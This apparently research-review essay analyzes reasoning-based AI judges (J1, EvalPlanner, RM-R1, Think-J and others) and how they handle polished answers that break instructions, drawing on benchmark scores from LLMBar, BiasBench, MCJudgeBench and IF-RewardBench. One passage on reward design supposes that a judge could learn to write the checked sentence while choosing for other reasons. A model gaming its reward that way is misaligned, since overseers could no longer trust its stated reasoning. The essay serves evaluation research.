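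That verdict seems right, but the rubric behind it gave 40% of the weight to accuracy, 30% to comprehensiveness, 20% to clarity and 10% to helpfulness, and none to whether an answer does what the user asked. A judge using the same rubric on the rivers pair would probably prefer the descriptions, since both answers are accurate and the descriptions are more comprehensive. RM-R1 writes a new rubric for each question, so it might well add an item for "Give only the names", though its reward doesn't require it to.

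Some of the chains that these judges imitate were also written to fit a verdict already given. When Chen and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write example chains, about a quarter (roughly 2,200 of 8,700) reached the wrong verdict, mostly on harder chat tasks. They gave each faulty chain and the correct verdict to OpenAI's o3, which wrote a new chain leading to that verdict. The offline version of Think-J works this way by design. A second model, called the critic, receives a verdict and writes reasoning for it. This is the wrong verdict when the judge was right, to create a negative example, and the right verdict when the judge was wrong.

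The judges learn from text in which the verdict came before the reasons, and nothing in the procedure checks whether the reasons would have been enough to reach that verdict. This doesn't prove that the finished judges rationalize, because a teacher who knows the answer can still explain a valid way of reaching it.

The papers disagree about whether longer reasoning chains help. Adding a small bonus for chains of more than 120 tokens lowered *JudgeLRM*'s F1 score on PandaLM from 75.1 to 71.3, and Huang and colleagues decided against a length reward because longer thinking did not reliably improve accuracy. But Chen and colleagues found that a 14B judge improved steadily as they raised its limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens. That judge started from a model that already wrote long chains, so part of the improvement may come from no longer cutting those chains off.

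### Scores on off-instruction pairs

None of the five papers lists LLMBar as a separate benchmark, but four report Chat Hard.

| Judge | Base model | Before training | After training | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPlanner | Llama 3.1 70B | 70.2% | 89.4% | Saha and colleagues |
| EvalPlanner | Llama 3.3 70B | 77.4% | 89.5% | Saha and colleagues |
| J1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 46.1% | 80.3% | Whitehouse and colleagues |
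| J1 | Llama 3.3 70B | 77.4% | 90.1% | Whitehouse and colleagues |
| RM-R1 | Qwen 2.5 32B | 74.3% | 83.1% | Chen and colleagues |
| Think-J | Llama 3 8B | 44.7% | 74.3% | Huang and colleagues |
| Think-J | Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.9% | 78.6% | Huang and colleagues |
| Think-J | Qwen 2.5 32B | 74.0% | 83.2% | Huang and colleagues |

With 456 pairs, such a score has a standard error of about two points, and all these gains are far larger. The two smallest Llama judges went from below chance to between 74% and 80%.

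Only Whitehouse and colleagues also tested prompted reasoning models in their main comparison, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.6% and o1-mini 78.7%. The larger J1 judge beat DeepSeek-R1, a much bigger general reasoning model, by 6.5 points on these pairs. RM-R1 and Think-J at 32B are level with DeepSeek-R1, though this compares results from different papers.

*JudgeLRM* evaluates its models on the JudgeLM and PandaLM test sets and reports no Chat Hard figure. Chen and colleagues tested JudgeLRM on Chat Hard and got 56.4%, but they don't state which size they used. Huang and colleagues report 56.9% for the untrained Qwen 2.5 7B. If Chen and colleagues used the 7B version, training with GPT-4's scores did not improve its Chat Hard result, even though the training raised agreement with human labels on PandaLM from 64.0% to 78.3%.

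It's less clear that the reasoning produces the gains. Huang and colleagues also trained judges on the same pairs to give only a verdict. When trained on HelpSteer2, the 7B Qwen judge scored 75.9% on Chat Hard without reasoning and 78.6% with it. When trained on HH-RLHF, it scored 74.3% without reasoning and 70.2% with it. The Llama judge did far better with reasoning on both datasets, but training it on verdicts alone with HelpSteer2 had damaged it generally, lowering its RewardBench average from 68.8% to 54.6%. Chen and colleagues found almost no difference on RewardBench as a whole, with 90.9% for verdict-only training on the full data and 91.4% for RM-R1. RM-R1 did clearly better on two other benchmarks. Saha and colleagues found a larger difference on RewardBench, with 86.2% for verdicts alone and 90.5% for EvalPlanner.

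Reinforcement learning with a simple prompt raised RM-R1's 32B base model from 74.3% to 81.5% on Chat Hard. Asking for rubrics brought it to 82.5%, sorting tasks by type to 82.6%, and first training it to imitate reasoning chains to 83.1%. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but it supplied about four-fifths of the gain on Chat Hard.

In Think-J, by contrast, most of the improvement came from copying a reasoning model's judgments on a few hundred well-chosen pairs. Imitating 707 reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1 raised the 7B Qwen model's score from 56.9% to 75.2%. Further training on HelpSteer2 added 3.4 points, while further training on HH-RLHF lowered the score by 5 points.

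Generating new reasoning chains during training also doesn't clearly beat learning from stored ones. Trained on the same pairs, J1 and EvalPlanner score within a point of each other on Chat Hard at 70B. At 8B, Whitehouse and colleagues report 84.0% for EvalPlanner and 80.3% for J1, though J1 has the higher RewardBench average.

### Training pairs that resemble the test

J1 and EvalPlanner, the judges with the highest Chat Hard scores, were trained on pairs made in much the same way as those in the test. Both use a method from *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) for their chat prompts, which make up about 17,000 of the 22,000 prompts. A model answers the user's instruction to produce the winning answer. It then writes a modified instruction that is "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the original and gives a high-quality answer to that. This second answer is used as the losing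 answer to the original instruction.

The losing answers in LLMBar's GPTInst and Neighbor subsets also respond to a similar instruction, and these two subsets make up 226 of the 456 pairs in Chat Hard. A judge could do well on them just by learning to spot an answer written for a slightly different request.

In LLMBar, however, the loser is also the more polished answer, because a weaker model wrote the winner. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, the same model writes both, so the two answers should be about equally polished. The training pairs teach a judge that an answer to the wrong request should lose, but they don't specifically teach it to resist polish. Some pairs may still look just like the rivers pair. If the model had changed "Name three rivers in France. Give only the names" to "Describe three rivers in France", it would have answered with the three descriptions.

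Saha and colleagues report one experiment that separates the effect of pairs with altered instructions from other effects of training. They trained one version of EvalPlanner on only 2,500 maths problems, where the losing answer is a failed solution, and another on only 2,500 chat prompts. From a base of 70.2% on Chat Hard, the maths version reached 79.8% and the chat version 82.9%. The chat version's lead amounts to about 14 test pairs and could partly be chance. The maths version gained nearly ten points without seeing any altered instructions, which is half of the full model's gain of 19.2 points. The other half could come from familiarity with altered instructions, more training, or both.

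Results on other tests suggest that familiarity plays some part. The judge from *Self-Taught Evaluators* learned from 20,000 pairs made by the same recipe. It scored 85.1% on Chat Hard, about 15 points above Llama 3.1 70B. Its gain was much smaller on FollowBenchEval, where the same model wrote both answers to the same instruction and one answer breaks a constraint. It got 96 of those 205 pairs right in both orders, compared with 91 for Llama 3.1 70B.

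EvalPlanner did improve at both. Starting from the same Llama model, it got 116 of the 205 pairs right, so its training on plans and executions seems to carry over to new kinds of pairs. The 70B version of J1 improved more, scoring 69.3% compared with 52.2% for its base model. But DeepSeek-R1, which J1 had beaten by 6.5 points on Chat Hard, scored 71.7% here, so J1's lead over a general reasoning model disappeared on a test unlike J1's training data.

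The contrast is sharper on pairs from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions whose constraints a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words. J1's 8B judge gained 34.2 points on Chat Hard but only 1.2 on these pairs, from 52.8% to 54.0%. The 70B judge gained 5 points, from 62.3% to 67.3%. The judges may be failing here because they count badly rather than because they overlook constraints. Still, a program can also verify "Give only the names", and the large gains on Chat Hard are a poor guide to how well a judge would enforce it.

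RM-R1 and Think-J do not use this recipe, so their gains on Chat Hard are harder to attribute to familiarity. Familiarity can't be ruled out entirely, because both use data from the Skywork collection. RM-R1's data includes 8,504 pairs from the OffsetBias dataset, which Chen and colleagues describe as chat data about length bias, without explaining how the losing answers were produced.

### Paying for the check itself

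The five methods reward a judge for its verdicts, scores, formatting, consistency when the order of the answers changes, or strength of preference. None rewards it for checking a constraint, so a judge can earn the reward even when its reasoning ignores part of the instruction.

Rewarding the reasoning is possible in principle. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) does it for general reasoning models. The model proposes rubrics for its own reasoning, and each chain of thought gets a score between 0 and 1 for how well it satisfies the valid rubrics. That score is combined with a reward of 1 or −1 for the final answer.

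Suppose a similar bonus in the rivers example gave a chain an extra half point for stating whether each answer contains only names. The four rewards would be 1.5, 1, 0 and 1.5, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.61. The two chains that included this check would have an advantage of 0.82. The one that favored the bare list for its readability would have an advantage of zero, so the update would no longer reinforce it.

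However, someone would have to decide which checks count and confirm that each chain included them. A second model could do both, but it might miss the same constraints as the judge. The bonus would also go to chains in which the judge identified the violation but still preferred the descriptions, so it would do more to stop judges from overlooking violations than from giving them too little weight. And a judge could learn to write the required sentence about the names but choose between the answers for other reasons.

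## Reasoning judges against their plain counterparts

J1 and EvalPlanner differ from their base models both in the answer pairs they have seen and in how long they reason, so we can't credit all of their gains to reasoning. A more direct test gives the same answer pairs to a general reasoning model and a plain model from the same family. *Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, a separate paper from Think-J) reports this test on four pairs of open models. The reasoning judge won all four comparisons on LLMBar but lost all four on BiasBench, another set of answer pairs built to mislead judges.

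### Wins on one test, losses on the other

| Plain judge | Reasoning judge | LLMBar, plain → reasoning | Change in points | BiasBench, plain → reasoning | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 76.49% → 79.00% | +2.5 ± 3.3 | 81.25% → 65.00% | −16.3 ± 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 67.71% → 79.31% | +11.6 ± 3.5 | 82.50% → 67.50% | −15.0 ± 6.7 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | Qwen3-30B Thinking | 59.25% → 83.07% | +23.8 ± 3.5 | 81.25% → 77.50% | −3.8 ± 6.4 |
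| Qwen3-Next-80B Instruct | Qwen3-Next-80B Thinking | 64.55% → 77.55% | +13.0 ± 3.6 | 80.00% → 75.00% | −5.0 ± 6.6 |

The accuracies are from the paper. The figures after ± are standard errors, estimated roughly with

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies and *n* is the number of pairs in the test. A change of less than two standard errors could easily be chance.

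One can work out *n* from the scores. Six of the eight LLMBar scores correspond to a whole number of correct verdicts out of 319, the size of LLMBar's adversarial set. R1's 79.00%, for example, is 252 pairs. The two Qwen3-Next scores don't fit, perhaps because a few verdicts were unreadable. All eight BiasBench scores correspond to whole numbers out of 80. If the judges had seen every pair in both orders, some of these scores should have included half a pair, so it seems each judge saw each pair only once. A preference for whichever answer came first could therefore have affected any of the scores.

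On BiasBench, the reasoning judges got 13, 12, 3 and 4 fewer pairs right than their plain counterparts. The two small losses could well be chance. Even if every changed verdict had gone from right to wrong, three fair coin flips all land the same way a quarter of the time, and four do so an eighth of the time. The two large losses are each a little over two standard errors. For DeepSeek, the loss would be significant at the usual 5% level in a pair-by-pair test unless R1 had also corrected at least 13 of the 15 pairs that V3 got wrong.

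On LLMBar, the three Qwen gains are all more than three standard errors. DeepSeek's gain is 8 pairs, or less than one.

In all four pairs of models, reasoning evidently helped more on LLMBar than on BiasBench. The changes on the two tests differ by 18 to 28 points, which is at least 2.4 standard errors. Some of the individual changes are less well supported, and only two pairs give good evidence that reasoning did harm.

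DeepSeek's R1 narrowly beat V3 on LLMBar, but V3 led by 85.1% to 81.6% on Chat Hard, which contains the same adversarial pairs. V3's two results can't come from the same run. It judged 388 of the 456 Chat Hard pairs correctly, and only 137 of those pairs lie outside the adversarial set, so it must have got at least 251 adversarial pairs right, compared with 244 in the LLMBar test. Huang and colleagues mainly used each dataset's default prompt, and a different prompt may have been enough to put V3 ahead. QwQ also beat Qwen2.5 on both tests, but its lead on Chat Hard, 80.8% to 76.1%, was less than half as large as on LLMBar.

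Within LLMBar, R1 gained 9 pairs on GPTInst and 8 on Manual, but lost 8 on Neighbor, the largest subset, and 1 on GPTOut. QwQ gained 8 to 12 pairs on every subset.

A family's gain on LLMBar depended mostly on how poorly its plain judge had done. The four reasoning judges scored within six points of one another, while the plain judges' scores spanned 17 points, with the two newest plain models lowest. On BiasBench, the plain judges scored between 80.0% and 82.5%, and the reasoning judges between 65.0% and 77.5%. The two reasoning judges from early 2025, R1 and QwQ, did worse than the two Qwen3 models from later that year. Reasoning judges' weakness on BiasBench may have been shrinking, but 80 pairs are too few to be confident of that.

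Elsewhere the reasoning judges mostly did better than their plain counterparts. All four had higher overall scores on RewardBench, and three did on JudgeBench. The exception was R1, which scored 80.5% on JudgeBench to V3's 84.2%. The reasoning judges also changed their verdicts more often when prompted to judge on one named quality alone.

### What BiasBench contains

In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) built BiasBench (EvalBiasBench in the paper) from the mistakes of earlier judges. They ran six judges, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, on existing test sets such as LLMBar and looked for what the wrongly preferred answers had in common. They then tested each suspected bias on further examples and kept the six for which the judges consistently did worse. They selected, edited or wrote 80 pairs to represent these biases, and worked on each pair until they all agreed on which answer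 was right.

Park and colleagues dropped some suspected biases, including preferences for bullet points and a friendly tone, so BiasBench covers length and detail but not formatting and tone, which also count as polish. Outside the length category, they kept the longer answer in each pair under twice the length of the shorter one so that length would not interfere with the other biases.

Huang and colleagues published scores by category for two of their four pairs of models. As counts of correct verdicts, they are as follows.

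| Category | Pairs | What the losing answer does | DeepSeek, plain → reasoning | Qwen 32B, plain → reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 17 | Runs longer than the better answer | 15 → 10 | 12 → 9 |
| Concreteness | 14 | Offers figures, citations or technical terms | 13 → 10 | 14 → 11 |
| Content continuation | 12 | Continues the supplied text instead of doing the task | 10 → 5 | 11 → 8 |
| Empty reference | 13 | Invents material that the user forgot to supply | 12 → 12 | 13 → 12 |
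| Familiar knowledge | 12 | Gives a well-known fact or saying in place of what the user asked for | 7 → 7 | 7 → 7 |
| Nested instruction | 12 | Answers a question inside the supplied text | 8 → 8 | 9 → 7 |
| Total | 80 | | 65 → 52 | 66 → 54 |

The two tests don't neatly separate polish from disobedience, because in 36 of BiasBench's 80 pairs the losing answer, by definition, fails to do what the user asked. These pairs make up the content continuation, familiar knowledge and nested instruction categories.

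In some of the length pairs, one answer also breaks the instruction. One pair's instruction asks for a quick story on the theme of adventure that includes the words "sailors" and "boat". The shorter story uses both words, while the longer one has a treasure map and a dragon but uses neither word. Prometheus 2, one of the older specialized judges, wrote that both stories included the required words and chose the longer one for its detail. This missed violation closely resembles the rivers pair, since a judge only has to look for two words to catch it.

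The concreteness pairs instead mostly test honesty. In one pair, the user asks whether exercise is good for mental health. The worse answer cites a 2019 study and claims that vigorous exercise can even cure symptoms, while the better one just recommends exercise. Neither breaks a constraint, but the first claims too much. The empty reference pairs also mostly test honesty. If a user asks for a summary and forgets to attach the text, the right response is to say that it is missing.

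### Do reasoning judges score against a list of qualities?

Huang and colleagues attribute the contrast to how reasoning judges work. Such a judge often scores an answer systematically against a set of metrics, and it gives too much credit to an answer that does well on those metrics because it is long or full of specifics. When an answer clearly departs from the instruction, as in LLMBar, the same thoroughness helps the judge avoid being misled.

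The counts by category only partly fit this explanation. R1 and QwQ together got 25 fewer pairs right than their plain counterparts. Length accounts for 8 of the 25 and concreteness for 6, as the explanation predicts, but content continuation accounts for 8 as well. In these pairs, the user might supply the opening of a story and ask for a summary, and the losing answer continues the story instead. This departs from the instruction as clearly as anything in LLMBar, yet R1 preferred the losing answer in 7 of 12 pairs, while V3 did so in 2 of 12. Nested instructions account for 2 more, so 10 of the 25 come from categories in which the losing answer misses the instruction by definition.

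If reasoning judges only checked answers against a list of general qualities, they should have done worse on LLMBar too, as plain judges did when Liu and colleagues told them to compare answers aspect by aspect. Instead, they did better. Their lists must include following the instruction, presumably with enough weight to reject an answer to the wrong question but not always enough to reject one that is merely too long. R1 and QwQ made up most of their deficit on BiasBench when Huang and colleagues gave them an evaluation plan to follow, which lends this explanation some support.

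The explanation also implies that R1's errors were mostly outweighed violations, which the accuracy figures can't confirm.

Plain judges can also be prone to scoring on general qualities. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), an ensemble of judges, most of them plain Llama models, rated short stories on five literary qualities. The ensemble put the reasoning model's story first in 59 of 60 pairs, while human readers gave those stories only 55.2% of their votes.

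### The same model with its reasoning switched off

Some models can answer with or without reasoning, using the same weights. Comparing the two modes removes any difference in training, which comparing R1 with V3 can't do. A model with its reasoning switched off is not quite a plain judge, because it was trained to reason at length, but it is the closest match available.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* compares reasoning judges with their plain counterparts, using three small Qwen3 models and showing each pair of answers in both orders. These are the results on Chat Hard.

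| Model | Reasoning off | Off, with a rubric | Off, with a reference answer | Reasoning on | Computation, relative to reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 44.5% | 44.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% | 1.7× |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 46.6% | 49.7% | 49.6% | 60.1% | 1.6× |
| Qwen3 4B | 60.1% | 68.9% | 70.3% | 78.8% | 1.9× |

The 4B model gained 18.7 points from reasoning, about six standard errors, and no difference in training data can explain it. The smallest model scored below chance with or without reasoning. Giving the 4B model a rubric for each type of task, or a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, closed roughly half of the gap. Showing it seven worked examples did about as well, at 69.4%, but took more than seven times the original computation.

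Safety was an exception. On RewardBench's safety pairs, which test whether a refusal is appropriate, the 4B model scored 95.3% with a rubric and no reasoning, and 87.7% with reasoning and no rubric. The rubric stated the refusal policy, and longer reasoning can't supply a rule the judge hasn't been given. The same may be true of a rule that puts the instruction ahead of helpful detail.

The study also tested the effect of length directly. It used a second model to pad the losing answers in the part of RewardBench with verifiable answers, then measured how often the 4B judge kept its verdict. On Chat Hard, the judge kept it 59.5% of the time without reasoning and 71.9% with reasoning. On reasoning tasks, the figures were 88.3% and 95.1%.

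This seems to contradict BiasBench, where R1 and QwQ got 19 of 34 verdicts right on the length pairs, while their partners got 27. One possible reason is that padding leaves the original mistake in place, so a judge that works out the answer itself can find the mistake and ignore the extra words. It can't do this when an answer's only fault is that it goes beyond what the user wanted. The measures also differ, since the padding test counts consistent verdicts and BiasBench counts correct ones. Finally, the switching experiment isolates the act of reasoning, while R1 and V3 differ in many other ways.

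### What reasoning costs, and where it pays

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of experiment with the 1.7B, 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3 in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML. Their judges wrote an explanation in both the reasoning and non-reasoning modes. The prompts differed only in that the non-reasoning one asked for a short explanation, so the experiment compares long reasoning with a short prompted explanation.

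Reasoning raised the overall accuracy of the Qwen3 judges at every size, from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7B model, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4B model, and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8B model. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.3%, while a version of it that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.9%. The reasoning mode used about 6 times as many tokens for the two larger Qwen3 models and 19 times as many for the smallest.

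Those multiples are very different from the 1.6 to 1.9 on Chat Hard, probably because Zhang and colleagues count the tokens a judge generates, while *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* counts all computation, including processing the prompt. Both modes have to process the instruction and two answers, which makes the ratio between them smaller. For a developer who cares about waiting time, the number of generated tokens is more relevant, since a judge generates them one after another.

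The gains depended heavily on the task. Zhang and colleagues found the largest gains, with the least extra computation, in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, reasoning helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. They don't report separate results for pairs in which one answer breaks the instruction. LLMBar is part of a chat category of 814 pairs, about half of which come from other, often easier sets, so the overall chat result can't show how the judges handled a broken instruction.

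Their case studies are more informative on this point. In one mathematics pair, the judge without reasoning picked the answer with the more detailed explanation, even though that answer had miscounted the factors of 7 in a product. With reasoning, the judge did the sum itself,

$$\left\lfloor \tfrac{50}{7} \right\rfloor + \left\lfloor \tfrac{50}{49} \right\rfloor = 7 + 1 = 8,$$

and picked the other answer. Here reasoning did defeat polish, because the judge could calculate something that exposed it.

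In another pair, the judge did worse with reasoning. The user had asked a medical multiple-choice question with a single correct option. Without reasoning, the judge chose the right answer, partly because that answer gave only one option, as requested. With reasoning, the judge wrongly concluded that a different option was correct, faulted the right answer for not supporting it, and chose the other answer as more comprehensive and accurate. Zhang and colleagues describe a general pattern in which reasoning widens the scope of the evaluation and brings in irrelevant considerations. In this example, the judge's mistake about the correct option seems to have done at least as much damage. Both cases are hand-picked, so they don't show how common such errors are.

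Zhang and colleagues asked the Qwen3 models before each verdict whether they needed to reason, and the models answered yes at least 99.5% of the time. A small separate network, trained to decide this from the text of each pair, did better. For the Llama models, it reached 80.9% accuracy with about 2.9 times the tokens of the non-reasoning judge, while reasoning on every pair reached 79.9% with 4.1 times the tokens. Reasoning on only some pairs can be more accurate than reasoning on all of them only if reasoning turns some correct verdicts into wrong ones, which may not happen often, since the margin is one point.

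### What else differs within a pair

The two kinds of comparison measure different things. As *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* points out, the training that produced R1 changed the model's objective, data and style together, so one can't attribute a difference from V3 to any one of them. Switching reasoning off avoids this problem, but it only tests the effect of reasoning in a model already trained to reason. If that training also improved the verdicts the model gives without reasoning, the test will understate the training's benefit. It will also overstate the benefit of the reasoning itself if the developers put less effort into the mode without reasoning.

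Training data alone can change a judge's LLMBar score by as much as the gap between a reasoning model and its plain counterpart. Park and colleagues trained a Llama 3 8B judge on ordinary preference data plus 8,504 new pairs, and it scored 81.4% on LLMBar while giving verdicts without reasoning first. They made 3,062 of the new pairs by adapting the method used to build LLMBar's GPTInst subset. Without those 3,062 pairs, the judge scored 67.2%, and this 14-point drop is larger than QwQ's lead over Qwen2.5. A reasoning model whose later training included similar data could beat its plain counterpart for the same reason. RM-R1 was trained on all 8,504 pairs, so some of its gain on Chat Hard may also come from the GPTInst-style pairs.

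The prompts may also contribute to the contrast between LLMBar and BiasBench. In 2023, a rule that puts the instruction first helped GPT-4 considerably. If only one test's default prompt contains such a rule, the judges applied different standards on the two tests.

Both tests were also public before any of the eight models in the Huang comparison came out, LLMBar since October 2023 and BiasBench since July 2024, so their pairs and labels may have been in the models' training data. LLMBar is more likely to have leaked, since it is older and RewardBench includes it, and a reasoning model trained later than its partner would have had more chances to be trained on it. Leakage could therefore produce a gain on LLMBar without one on BiasBench. It can't easily explain the switching results, because both modes share whatever the model has memorized. The two tests may also overlap, because Park and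 colleagues drew some of their pairs from existing test sets, and LLMBar was among the sets they searched.

How the pairs were selected probably favors the reasoning judges on LLMBar. If today's plain models make some of the same mistakes as the ChatGPT model that Zeng and colleagues used as a filter, the pairs are harder for them than for a judge that works differently. But Park and colleagues also started from the errors of judges without long reasoning, and the reasoning judges still did worse on their pairs.

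Most of LLMBar's losing answers also come from models of 2023 or earlier, and they are often easy to spot because they answer a different question. A current model told to name three rivers would probably name the right ones and then add a sentence on each, rather than answer a different question. That mistake is closer to BiasBench's length pairs, where R1 and QwQ lost 8 of the 25 verdicts. Park and colleagues caution that people wrote some of their misleading answers by hand, and that models in real use may not produce anything like them.

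The judges are all open models from 2025 or earlier. Huang and colleagues left out closed models because outsiders can't tell how a company's reasoning and non-reasoning versions are related. The newer reasoning judges in their comparison lost only 3 and 4 pairs on BiasBench, so R1's loss of 13 is a poor basis for predicting how a frontier judge of late 2026 would do.

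## Checking constraints one at a time

A judge may choose the river descriptions for reasons other than their polish. If it can't tell whether an answer contains only names, it would make the same mistake with a dull second answer, or with no second answer at all. The verdict on a pair of answers looks the same in either case, so it can't reveal the cause. Constraint-level tests can reveal this inability, because the judge sees a single answer and a list of constraints, and decides whether the answer satisfies each one. It doesn't have to find the constraints in the instruction, and it has no rival answer to prefer. Its errors are then missed violations, which one can count directly, and false alarms about constraints that the answer satisfies.

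### When always saying "yes" scores 85%

In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 653 constraints from 141 instructions. They had a small model, Qwen3-4B, write one answer to each instruction because stronger models break too few constraints. Human annotators then labelled each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no".

One instruction asks for two grammatical sentences that avoid the letter "e". The answer reads, "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." It has two grammatical sentences, so two of the three constraints get a "yes". The third gets a "no" because the first sentence avoids the letter but the second uses it in "near", "lone" and "tree". A judge only has to look at the letters to see this, and nothing in the answer is impressive enough to distract it.

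Across the benchmark, the answers satisfy 555 constraints, violate 65 and partly satisfy 33. A judge that always said "yes" would be right on 555 of 653, or 85%. Eight of the eleven settings that Lee and colleagues tested scored lower than that. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 85.8%, which is only 5 more constraints than always saying "yes" would get right.

The F1 score is more informative, because one can calculate it for each label separately:

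$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}}$$

For the label "no", a hit is a violated constraint that the judge labels "no", a miss is a violated constraint that it labels "yes" or "partial", and a false alarm is any other constraint that it labels "no". Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. The judge that always outputs "yes" has an F1 of 0.92 on "yes" and zero on "partial" and "no", so its macro-F1 is 0.31.

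Benchmarks that rely on a judge don't always report such a breakdown. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to check the constraints that a program can't, and cites its 0.82 agreement with human annotators as evidence that the judge is reliable. If that figure is the share of matching verdicts, and the answers satisfied four-fifths of the constraints, a judge that marked every constraint as satisfied would have scored about 0.80.

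### Reasoning on and off

Lee and colleagues ran four commercial models with and without reasoning, and a fifth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, only with it.

| Judge | Accuracy, off → on | Macro-F1, off → on | Unstable verdicts, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77.5% → 80.9% | 0.592 → 0.616 | 9.5% → 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.1% → 82.8% | 0.607 → 0.637 | 5.7% → 5.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.2% → 84.8% | 0.585 → 0.603 | 2.9% → 14.1% |
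| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85.5% → 83.6% | 0.518 → 0.569 | 7.4% → 14.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | on only: 85.8% | on only: 0.598 | on only: 6.6% |

Macro-F1 rose for all four models. The gains are small, and any single gain could be chance because only 98 constraints have a label other than "yes". If a coin toss decided whether each score rose or fell, though, all four would rise only one time in sixteen.

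Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got 12 fewer constraints right with reasoning, yet its macro-F1 rose the most, probably because it marked fewer constraints as satisfied. For example, if it caught 15 more violations but wrongly faulted 27 more satisfied constraints, it would get 12 fewer right, but its macro-F1 could still rise. Whether that is an improvement depends on the use. A developer who wants to catch answers that break "Give only the names" might accept the extra false alarms.

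The last column counts each judge's unstable verdicts. Lee and colleagues ran each judge five times on the same prompt, with some randomness in its choice of words, and counted a verdict as unstable if any run gave a different label. Reasoning raised the number of unstable verdicts from 19 to 92 for Claude Haiku 4.5 but lowered it slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Lee and colleagues suggest that reasoning may change how judges settle borderline constraints. Verdicts also have more chances to vary when a judge reasons, because a long chain of reasoning can develop differently on each run.

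All the judges did worst on constraints labelled "partial", which most of them usually mistook for satisfied. For example, if the instruction is "Give only the names", an answer that puts the heading "Rivers of France" above three bare names might count as partial, but many judges would probably mark it as satisfied.

### Violations by models that were trying to comply

Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, measured the same skill on a larger scale, with 842 instructions and 6,011 answers. All the answers to a given instruction came from a single model, so they differ little in style. For the test of how well judges rank pairs of answers, annotators also dropped pairs that differed a lot in style or writing quality. In the remaining pairs, the better answer was longer 49% of the time. Polish therefore can't explain much of the judges' error on this benchmark.

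The answers satisfy 74.6% of their constraints. The best judge, Gemini-3-Pro, identified the violated ones with an F1 of 0.681, compared with 0.744 for human annotators who had not helped build the dataset. Open models scored much lower.

| Judge | Reasoning | F1, satisfied constraints | F1, violated constraints | Violations caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | | 0.923 | 0.744 | 68% |
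| Gemini-3-Pro | Yes | 0.909 | 0.681 | 60% |
| GLM-4.6 | Yes | 0.880 | 0.531 | 43% |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 0.865 | 0.455 | 36% |
| Qwen-3-32B | Yes | 0.853 | 0.336 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.845 | 0.335 | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | No | 0.840 | 0.251 | 17% |

The last column is an estimate from the two F1 scores. Let *F*₊ be the F1 on satisfied constraints, *F*₋ the F1 on violated ones, and *e* the share of all constraints that the judge gets wrong. The definition of F1 then gives

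$$e\left(1 + \frac{F_+}{2(1-F_+)} + \frac{F_-}{2(1-F_-)}\right) = 1$$

and the term with *F*₋, multiplied by *e*, is the share of all constraints that are violations the judge caught. For Qwen-3-32B, *e* is 0.241 and the caught violations make up 0.061 of all constraints. Violations make up 0.254 of them, so the judge caught about 24%. The estimate is rough, because Wen and colleagues averaged F1 scores over instructions instead of pooling the constraints.

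Qwen-3-32B thus missed about three in four violations, even though the answers differed little in polish. The same model chose correctly on 82.1% of LLMBar's adversarial pairs, so it is evidently much easier to notice that an answer addresses the wrong question than that it breaks one rule out of five.

QwQ-32B and Qwen-3-32B both reasoned in this comparison, so QwQ's lead doesn't show whether reasoning helps. Qwen-3-32B's reasoning was on in the main results, because Wen and colleagues use its ranking score from them as the starting point for an experiment in which they switch its reasoning off. Even with reasoning, Qwen-3-32B did no better on violations than Llama 3.3 70B, a plain judge twice its size.

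### A list of constraints helps more than reasoning

The experiment that does isolate reasoning measures how well judges rank answers. When a judge checks an answer against *n* constraints, the answer's score is the share that it passes,

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} j_k$$

where *j*ₖ is 1 if the judge thinks the answer satisfies constraint *k* and 0 otherwise. Wen and colleagues say that one answer is truly better than another only if it satisfies every constraint that the other does and at least one more. Kendall's correlation measures how well the judge's order matches the true one, from 1 for a perfect match through 0 for no relation to −1 for the reverse order. The judges also ranked the same answers without a list, by comparing them two at a time and saying which was better overall.

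| What the judge does | Qwen-3-32B, reasoning off → on | GLM-4.6, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Checks a given list of constraints | 0.253 → 0.285 | 0.284 → 0.422 |
| Compares whole answers | 0.106 → 0.129 | 0.253 → 0.270 |

Reasoning helped in all four cases. For both models it helped more when the judge had a list to check, and for GLM-4.6 the gain was eight times as large with the list as without it. This supports the hypothesis that reasoning makes a judge check more carefully if something directs the reasoning to the constraints. But the experiment covered only two models and doesn't show how many more violations they caught.

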